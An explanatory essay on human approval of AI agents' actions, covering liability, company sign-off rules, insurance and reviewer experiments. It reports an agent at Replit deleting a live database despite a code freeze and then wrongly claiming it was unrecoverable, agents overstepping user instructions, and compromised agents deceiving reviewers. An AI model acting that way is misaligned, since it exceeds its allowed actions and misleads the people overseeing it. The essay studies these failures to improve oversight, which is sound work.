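In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path, and that Uber had supervised its test drivers poorly. Prosecutors charged the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on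 a phone and so bore some blame, but a job that consists of watching a car drive itself for hours makes that kind of lapse very likely.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) argues that the popular advice to name a human owner for every AI agent carries the same danger. That owner may have signed off on a system they didn't design, can't fully inspect and have little power to stop. The article cites interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions AI had made, though so few interviews can't show how common the problem is.

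Employees seldom pay the damages themselves, because the employer is liable and has more money. But they risk losing their job or professional licence or, in rare cases, being convicted of a crime. A clerk might therefore refuse to approve an agent's weekend work, even if the company would accept the risk.

One answer is to hold the person with real control responsible. SmarterArticles describes a Harvard group's proposal to do this by sorting AI agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. The UK's Senior Managers Regime similarly holds executives responsible for their part of a bank. Utah instead protects people without that control, and won't discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber for Doctronic's software. That is fair to the doctor, but it removes a reason to look at the case.

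A company can also give its reviewers enough time to read what they approve and the authority to stop the agent. If it won't pay for that, it would be more honest for the company to drop the sign-off and take responsibility for the agent's actions itself.

### What the case record can show

Very few courts have ruled on what an AI agent did. The chatbot in Moffatt only answered questions, Workday's software screened applications, and Quoine involved ordinary trading programs. The Perplexity case does involve an AI agent, but the dispute is about access to a website, and the order was only preliminary. None of these rulings depended on how long the software had worked without supervision.

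The court record is also a biased sample. Companies settle claims they expect to lose, many contracts send disputes to private arbitration, and someone who loses $50 to an agent's mistake rarely sues. The small number of judgments therefore can't show that agents rarely cause harm, or that companies that run them unsupervised rarely pay for it.

In these cases, courts have consistently been unwilling to treat software as a separate party that takes the blame, so it is risky to plan a multi-day run on the assumption that nobody will be liable for it. The cases are much less useful for predicting whether a judge would consider it negligent to have no reviewer, because that depends on what careful companies do at the time, and practice is changing faster than courts can rule. Moffatt waited about 15 months after the chatbot conversation for a decision. At the rate METR reports, agents' time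 horizons grow about eighteenfold in that time.

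## Company sign-off policies and insurance terms

A judge deciding whether a company was careless with its agent will want to know what careful companies do. Their internal policies are some evidence of that, but companies rarely publish them, and the best-known ones became public only after a failure. Few of these policies require a person to approve every action. Most let software restrict the agent while it works and involve a person when the work is about to reach customers. Insurers have mostly responded to AI by excluding it from cover, whether or not anyone reviewed its actions.

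### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Reporters often cite Amazon as a company that put people back in the loop, but Amazon denies having introduced the rule in question.

The first incident happened in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to the Financial Times, engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro fix a problem on its own, and a service that customers use to track their costs went down. A senior employee told the newspaper that there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted in The Stack. Amazon replied that the second outage never happened and that the first affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage.

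Amazon nevertheless made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. It also isn't clear whether the peer approves each change or only the access. If only the access needs approval, a colleague could approve an agent's permissions on Friday afternoon and the agent could use them all weekend.

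The second dispute began in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that a briefing note from senior vice president Dave Treadwell set out a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, reported that Amazon said no such requirement exists. In its own statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

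The two sides also disagree about the cause. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code.

Both accounts of the sign-off rule could be partly right. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day reset in which Treadwell introduced "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 of the most important retail systems. If the extra checks apply to everyone who changes those systems, with or without AI, Amazon can truthfully deny that it has a special rule for AI even though its engineers wait longer for approval.

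In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, a person was already in the loop. An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior colleague would have caught the mistake only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Amazon blames its systems for letting one person's error spread too far. Releasing changes to 1% of servers first would address that problem more directly than requiring a second person to approve them.

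Senior sign-off also takes a lot of time when agents write a lot of code. If a department makes 100 changes a day and a senior engineer needs 15 minutes for each, sign-off takes 25 hours a day, or the full working day of about three engineers. If agents triple the number of changes, it takes more than nine engineers.

### What Replit changed after an agent deleted a database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs apps from plain-English instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, told the agent to freeze the code of an app. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, then wrongly told him that nobody could restore it. A backup existed, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, and the app was only a demo, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr later explained that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation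 on backups.

Lemkin told the agent to change nothing without permission, so his freeze was in effect an approval rule. But it existed only as text in the agent's instructions. Replit used the same database for testing and the live app, so nothing outside the agent enforced the freeze.

According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of the development and live databases, a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch the code, and better ways to restore earlier versions. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that under the new arrangement, the agent works on the development database and a developer has to move changes into the live one by hand. For most apps, the agent can also view live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's current documentation.

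Replit therefore kept one human approval, at release, and made the earlier ones unnecessary. In September 2025, two months after the deletion, it launched a new version of its agent, advertised as able to work alone for up to 200 minutes, much longer than the previous version. A longer run is less worrying when the agent can't reach the live database. Digital Watch also reported plans to let the agent help move changes into the live database, so even the release approval may become less strict.

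### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's emergency brake

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The code's overriding aim is to keep people in meaningful control of AI, and it forbids models to evade oversight (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). Microsoft isn't training models on the draft yet. It plans to publish a revised version around the end of 2026, which will guide its models from 2027.

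The Journal reported in September that the draft also tells models to fail a task rather than work around a rule, which could matter a lot for unattended work. If the billing agent follows the code and discovers on Saturday night that it lacks permission to release its correction, it stops and leaves a note, even if it could have found an engineer's password in a configuration file. An unfinished job on Monday is annoying for the company, but much better than an agent that has broken into the company's servers.

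Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies shouldn't depend on a model behaving as the code says it should. Engineers can trace ordinary software's behaviour to a particular piece of source code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. He concludes that companies should treat even a well-behaved model like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control.

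Nadella's essay gives seven principles:

1. No model should be the only thing an important outcome depends on, or check its own work.
2. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can tamper with.
3. Companies should test the whole system continuously, including how it fails.
4. Companies should decide for themselves what a model can access and do.
5. Audits should be independent of the model they examine.
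6. Companies should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start.
7. After a failure, companies should promptly tell the people affected and share what went wrong.

None of these requires a person to approve each action. The sixth comes closest, saying that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) highlights its comparison with an emergency brake. If "always" includes nights and weekends, the company needs somebody on call, but that person can sleep as long as an alarm wakes them. This control rule is much like Article 14 of the AI Act.

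Nadella repeated the argument to a bank's customers and staff in Sydney in November, adding that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. These would have helped at AWS, where the trouble came from an engineer's overly broad role. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) compares an AI model to a brilliant analyst who still doesn't get signing rights on the company's treasury account. On this view, a more capable agent doesn't automatically get more freedom.

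Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it would profit if companies followed this advice, but the advice is still sound. The agent could not have deleted Lemkin's database if Replit had enforced the freeze outside the model.

### Tools that replace sign-off on every action

Companies have several ways to avoid asking a person about every action, and each leaves something uncovered.

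| Tool | What it does in the billing company's weekend run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission tiers | The agent edits code freely, asks before a release and can never delete an account | An action that somebody put in the wrong tier |
| Spending limits | No refund can exceed what the customer paid | Harm that isn't a payment, such as a misleading email |
| Isolated test environment | The five thousand edits and tests happen in a copy | Faults that appear only with real customers |
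| Reversible changes | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | Anything that has left the company |
| Automated reviewer | A second model checks each action before it takes effect | Mistakes that both models make |
| Approval at release | The manager approves the corrected program once | Faults that the manager doesn't notice |

Permission tiers work through a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. The program looks up each action the agent requests and allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. The billing run involves about 5,625 actions, counting the refunds and emails. At two minutes each, approving them all would take 187.5 hours and cost $11,250. If the company limits the refunds automatically and asks the manager only about the release and the wording of the email, the manager makes two decisions, which would cost $60 in total even at half an hour each.

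The hard part is assigning actions to tiers, because a category such as "run a database command" covers both reading a single record and erasing everything. Putting all database commands in the top tier will send the manager hundreds of requests, but putting them all in the bottom tier will eventually lead to the loss of a database. Having the agent work on a separate copy reduces the problem, because it can then have full powers over the copy and almost none over the original.

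Automated reviewers handle the cases that a fixed list can't anticipate. In March 2026 Anthropic added an "auto mode" to Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a second model checks risky actions so that the user doesn't have to approve them. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. That is a small sample. The miss rate would be alarming if the reviewer were the only protection for a live database, but it may be acceptable in a test copy. Nadella recommends using models to check each other but warns that a company can end up with one black box watching another, so the hard limits should be ordinary software.

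Approval at release is useful because one decision can cover a great deal of later activity. Once the manager has approved the billing company's corrected program, nobody has to approve each charge it makes.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Companies without their own policies can use the non-binding governance framework for AI agents that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, which is separate from the financial regulator's guidelines. Its four recommendations are to limit an agent's risks in advance, for instance by restricting its tools and data; make specific people accountable for the agent; apply technical controls before and after launch; and give users enough information to use it responsibly.

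The framework recommends human approval only at checkpoints that the organisation chooses. It suggests placing these before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletion and outgoing messages. It also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to check that their human oversight works.

For the billing company, those checkpoints would apply to the 312 refunds and 312 emails, which can wait in a queue until Monday, but not to the edits and tests. A storage company that followed the framework would have required someone to approve the 40 account deletions, or made them reversible so that a checkpoint was less important.

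### Terms that pass responsibility to the customer

Companies that buy AI must also contractually follow the seller's terms. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers bars them from letting AI make decisions or take actions "without appropriate human oversight" if this could seriously affect someone's legal or financial position, job prospects or human rights, or cause physical or psychological harm.

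A separate part covers systems that act with little or no human intervention. The customer must ensure that people can monitor the system, detect anomalies and step in when appropriate, especially for sensitive or irreversible actions that may cause harm. The customer must also build in warnings and remedies for failures, and document what the system can do. Because the wording is "appropriate", the customer decides how strict these control rules are until Microsoft objects. Microsoft can then cut off access at its sole discretion.

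The retailer's recruitment agent needs oversight under these terms because it affects people's chances of a job, but a recruiter who checks it twice a day and can cancel its rejections might provide enough. The coding agent that rewrites the stock-control software has to meet the conditions on monitoring and intervention, but it doesn't need approval under these terms.

Two of the largest model developers use stricter wording. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as employment, credit and insurance, without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review certain outputs in fields such as law, health care and finance before anyone acts on them or passes them on. This requirement covers only consumer-facing uses, so it doesn't apply when one business's agent deals with another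 business.

AI suppliers' terms of use come closest to approval rules, and they apply even in countries whose laws don't require human approval. But they cover roughly the same decisions about people as the AI Act and the GDPR, and most software work falls outside them. They are also hard to enforce, because a supplier can't easily see whether a recruiter read an application before approving the decision. The terms may have more effect after something goes wrong. A rejected applicant's lawyer could cite the employer's breach of them as evidence of carelessness, and the supplier could cite the same terms to argue that the harm wasn't its fault.

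Microsoft's terms make the customer responsible for legal compliance and require it to follow the current version of the terms. A company that plans its staffing around one version may therefore have to change that plan later. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella also says that a provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for what a model does on its behalf, which is consistent with the contracts.

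### Insurance exclusions for AI

Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defamation. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for all three kinds of harm when they arise out of generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for the group of wrongs that includes defamation, and a third is for policies that cover products and finished work. The wording defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content, including text and code, so it covers nearly every current agent.

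The exclusions also apply to work that a person has approved. If the billing agent emails a customer's employer and falsely accuses the customer of fraud, an insurer that added the exclusion can refuse to pay, even if the manager read the email first.

They change less for office agents than the headlines suggested, because general liability policies never covered most of the mistakes such agents make. Standard policies don't treat electronic data as property, so they didn't cover the storage company's deleted photos before 2026 either. Nor did they cover the $9,000 it lost on underpriced renewals. Professional liability or cyber insurance would cover losses like these, if any policy does.

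Some insurers have gone further in those lines. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. The exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators to let them offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own at that time. Taken literally, Berkley's wording would remove cover from an accountant who had AI draft a letter and then checked every line, so a company with such a policy would not gain cover by adding a human reviewer.

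A company that loses its insurance may still add a review, because it now bears the whole loss. With the figures used earlier, a $5 review saves the company $2 when it is insured and $10 when it isn't, so losing insurance makes the review worthwhile. But a better agent brings the saving back down to $2, and the company drops the review again. Exclusions therefore encourage review only until agents improve enough that review costs more than it saves.

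### Policies written for agents, and whether they require approval

Other insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, ties insurance for agents to certification under its own standard, AIUC-1, which involves repeated testing by outsiders. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced in February 2026 that it had obtained insurance this way.

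These insurers mainly want to know how often the agent fails and whether its failure rate is rising. It makes sense for them to care more about test results than human sign-off, because they can estimate their losses from ten thousand test conversations but have little idea how much a tired clerk's approval reduces those losses.

It is hard to find a published insurance policy that requires a person to approve every action an agent takes. Insurers and their customers usually keep negotiated conditions private, so some unpublished policies may well include this requirement. Insurance can also require human involvement in two less direct ways.

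Many fraud insurance policies cover a payment to an impostor only if staff confirmed any change of bank details by calling the supplier on a known number. Suppose an agent is paying invoices on a Saturday when an email arrives with new bank details for a supplier who is owed $80,000. If the agent updates the details and pays, and the email was fraudulent, the insurer may refuse the claim. The agent can avoid this by holding that payment and continuing with the others. It's unclear whether a call placed by the agent would satisfy a condition written for employees.

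The second comes from the company's own insurance application. If the company states there that staff review all payments and then lets an agent send them unattended, the insurer may be able to reject a claim or cancel the policy because the statement was false or is no longer true. The company's answer therefore has much the same effect as a requirement for human approval, even though the insurer never set one. A company that plans unsupervised runs should describe them to its insurer beforehand, even if the premium goes up.

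### Whether these policies will loosen

Companies may keep these policies permanently or drop them as agents fail less often. The evidence so far differs by type of rule.

Sign-off on individual actions looks temporary. Treadwell called Amazon's extra checks temporary from the start, and if Amazon kept to its schedule, they ended in June. Anthropic let users hand most approvals to a second model, and Robinhood made its trading confirmations optional. In each case, staff or customers had to spend time approving every action, though the great majority were harmless. Companies are also reluctant to pay for reviewers. Roytburg notes that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the months before it asked for more scrutiny of its code.

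Approval at release will probably last longer. Software companies had engineers review each other's code for decades before AI, and they kept reviewing the work of good engineers. A release can affect every customer at once, so reviewing it is worthwhile even when errors are too rare to justify reviewing a single refund. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant, told Rogelberg that companies moving quickly from human-centred coding to AI could skip safety checks and end up with long outages or lost data. Olejnik objects to speed for its own sake, not to using AI, and a release review slows work down at the point where a mistake would do the most damage.

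Limits outside the model may get stricter. Nadella expects more advanced models to need more advanced containment, because a capable agent can do more with any access it shouldn't have. This fits Replit's history of narrowing what its agent could reach and then letting it run for longer.

Amazon, Microsoft, Replit and Anthropic may not be typical, because they all sell AI tools. They have more expertise than most companies and a stronger interest in showing that agents can work without constant approval. A hospital or a small manufacturer might keep its sign-off rules for years because nobody has time to build permission tiers. The published policies also don't name a failure rate at which a company would remove an approval. Utah, by contrast, required 95% agreement with doctors before Nolla Health could move to its next stage. Without such a threshold, a company is as likely to loosen its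 rules because a competitor did as because its agent improved, and one deleted database could lead it to restore the approvals.

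## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

In the examples so far, a reviewer is assumed to catch half of an agent's harmful actions. How much an approval rule protects against harm depends on this share, which is *d* in the earlier inequality. If *d* is close to zero, the rule adds delay but very little protection.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to keep overseers aware of this automation bias.

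Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. This suggests that approval rules may become less effective as agents improve. But these experiments mostly measured average performance, while approval rules are meant to stop occasional serious mistakes.

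### Approving an agent's next action

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways that were hard to see. In one case, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the instructions.

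Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

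*d* was 45% with the plain prompt, close to the assumed half, and 76% with the best interface. Most of the gain came from giving reviewers more information. Rearranging the log's facts into one statement cut harmful approvals by another 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more, so that step may have had no effect.

Reviewers also refuse harmless actions. If the billing company's manager refused good refunds as often as the volunteers with the best interface refused harmless actions, 44 of 312 correct refunds would be refused. A real manager would probably refuse far fewer, because nearly all the refunds are correct and the manager would expect them to be. That expectation would also make a bad refund easier to miss.

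*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision of an agent on manipulative websites, for example ones with a box already ticked to share the user's data. Its 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others, which they could stop. With the pre-ticked box and similar defaults, 33% avoided the trap alone and 80% did so while supervising. Across the 16 kinds of trick, people did better as supervisors on ten, equally well on four and worse on two. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, but its own figures include the four ties.)

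The result is encouraging, but the study compared supervised agents with people working alone. Measuring what an approval rule adds requires a comparison with the agent working alone, and Operator avoided many of the tricks without help. Supervisors also noticed fewer manipulations, because they looked mainly at what the agent had clicked.

Reviewers struggle even more when an attacker controls the agent. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, found participants widely susceptible to deception by a compromised agent.

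### Checking finished work

Reviewing finished work gives people more time and more to look at. It doesn't seem to make errors much easier to find.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

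Participants did more checking than the study required in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain why they missed the fault, but much of their checking couldn't have found it. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose that fault. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the fault but didn't recognise what it meant.

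Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference is the time it takes to repair code. The 39% success rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the charges task.

Errors outside programming can be just as easy to miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that browses the web. One question was how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

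### How developers say they review

Observing ordinary work can show whether people review the way rule-makers assume, but not what share of errors they catch, because nobody knows how many errors there were.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them very experienced, in the summer of 2025. The developers described setting limits before a task, planning it with the agent, watching the agent work, and reviewing the result. They said they rarely watched the agent work, and mostly skimmed when they did. These are self-reports, which may be tidier than what the developers actually do, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers.

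Developers also took shortcuts when reviewing the result. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries. Some trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line looked reasonable. Relying on tests would have failed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where every silent fault passed the tests.

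A few developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues depended on someone knowing how it worked. But agent-written code is slow to read, and each time a developer asks for a correction, the agent may change something else, so the developer has to start the review again. The developers mostly avoided this problem by giving agents small tasks.

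*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Users have no reason to report damage that a prompt prevented, so these figures show how review fails but not how often.

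### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people get worse at reviewing agents' work the longer they rely on agents. Reviewers have to understand a task to judge the work, and they keep that understanding by doing the task themselves, which they no longer do once an agent takes it over. Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial automation in 1983, arguing that as machines improve, their operators get less practice at handling failures.

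Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add a second step that is specific to AI. Developers often train models on human approval. Tired reviewers approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training may reward agents for producing such work, which would make the next review worse. They present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

The best-known evidence for loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of patients they examined without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the drop.

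The evidence is thinner for agents, because much of what Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite concerns older automation, chat assistants or users' own impressions. The programming experiment does support their premise that reviewing takes skill in the underlying work. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the advanced group had only seven people. Frequent use of agents made no difference. None of this shows that agents erode the skill. Testing that would require following the same reviewers for months.

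Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan. The second is that agents improve faster than people can adapt. The second reason is weaker, because an improved agent also makes fewer errors for the reviewer to miss.

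The paper's remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, rotating reviewers, making them do some of the work without AI, and planting known errors to find out who is still paying attention. These are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them on people who review agents.

### What improves review

The evidence is strongest for better interfaces, since the volunteers who could see the user's instructions and the agent's history approved far fewer harmful actions. But a clearer display can also make people more confident in wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and had 12 new participants judge answers with and without it. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. Participants took 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer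 with the new interface, compared with 271 without it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

The most popular remedy is to ask people for fewer, more important approvals, but the evidence for it is weak. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a person is less safe than sending only some, because each request uses up attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated tired approvers and found that the best policy depended on the assumptions about fatigue. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were important. Choosing which actions need approval is also difficult. When people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

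In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

| How the participants gave permission | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
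|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed eight safe actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They wrote their own standing rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model removed nearly half the prompts and kept every one that mattered, but people blocked no more of the overreach. People who set standing rules did about 20 percentage points worse. In 114 of 140 cases they set the rule to "ask", which returned the decision to them later, and they then approved 67% of the overreach they saw. People who reviewed each action individually let through only 40%. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

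These results call for caution because Yan added people to the standing-rules group without randomising, and participants may have welcomed some of the overreach. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Participants also spent only about two minutes on their decisions, too little time to get tired, so the experiment didn't test whether fewer prompts reduce fatigue, which is the main reason to cut them.

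An agent's ability to flag its own doubtful work also affects how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems that were almost equally accurate without human review. To reach 76% reliability, humans had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

The timing of checks can help too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end with pauses at points chosen by a model, using 48 people who supervised agents that made mistakes. The pauses cut the time to finish by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them, because an early mistake no longer ruined the later steps. A company might therefore interrupt a long run even if no rule required it. The benefit should be smaller with better agents, though, since the agents in the study failed often.

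Some evidence also supports training. In the programming experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Everybody got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Their alertness also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if the pattern holds, a company that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert would have to plant them often.

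### From a twenty-minute session to a weekend

These experiments are short. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved actions for about 20 minutes, and Yan's participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes. None reviewed anything like the billing agent's weekend of work. Reading a log of at most 12 steps took a median of 39 seconds. At that pace, a reviewer would need at least five hours to review about 5,600 actions, and nobody has measured how many errors a reviewer still catches in the fifth hour.

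Errors were also unrealistically common in these experiments. Half of the actions were harmful in one and seven out of 18 in another, while a good agent might take one harmful action in a thousand. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share in routine approvals than they did in the laboratory.

Other differences suggest that managers might catch more errors than the participants did. A manager knows the company's customers, has a job to lose and can ask a colleague. Most participants had none of that, and one programmer admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. The agents in the older studies made mistakes that current agents wouldn't, and it is unclear whether the mistakes current agents still make are harder to spot.

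The most relevant result for long runs may be a small one from Hossain and colleagues. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with the full log and 7 of 30 with the summary of consequences. A run of several days would contain much longer chains.

### Drop the approval or restrict the agent

Ben Green examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Green concluded that people generally can't do the oversight these policies require. Green also concluded that the requirement itself causes harm, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems, since a person is supposedly in charge, and shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to the employee who approved the decision. A retailer might buy a recruitment agent that it would otherwise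 turn down as unfair, on the grounds that a recruiter confirms every rejection.

Even with the plain prompt, reviewers stopped 45 of every 100 harmful actions, so the experiments don't support the strongest version of this claim, that reviewers add nothing. But they let the other 55 through, and a system that is unacceptable without a reviewer doesn't become acceptable because a reviewer stops nearly half of its harmful actions. Green's argument about legitimacy therefore still largely holds.

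Weak review can lead to two opposite policies. One is to replace human approval with a safeguard that works better, so that a company can let its agents run through the weekend. Hossain and colleagues also tested a program that tracks where an agent's data came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. Without the program, two agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks. The program reduced those counts to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. It prevented about 88% of the forbidden actions, compared with 76% for the group of reviewers with the best interface. However, the test used small models and prepared attacks, and when parts of the record were missing, the program flagged only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

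The other policy is to restrict the agent until somebody shows that review works. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight is effective, before adopting it. Applied to companies, this would delay many unsupervised runs, possibly for years. It also risks comparing agents with an ideal reviewer when the real alternative is an overworked employee who also makes mistakes.

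Baum and colleagues propose that the agent follow rules written in advance and call a person only when a rule requires it. They point out that monitoring is the hardest part of a supervisor's job to sustain, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look normal.

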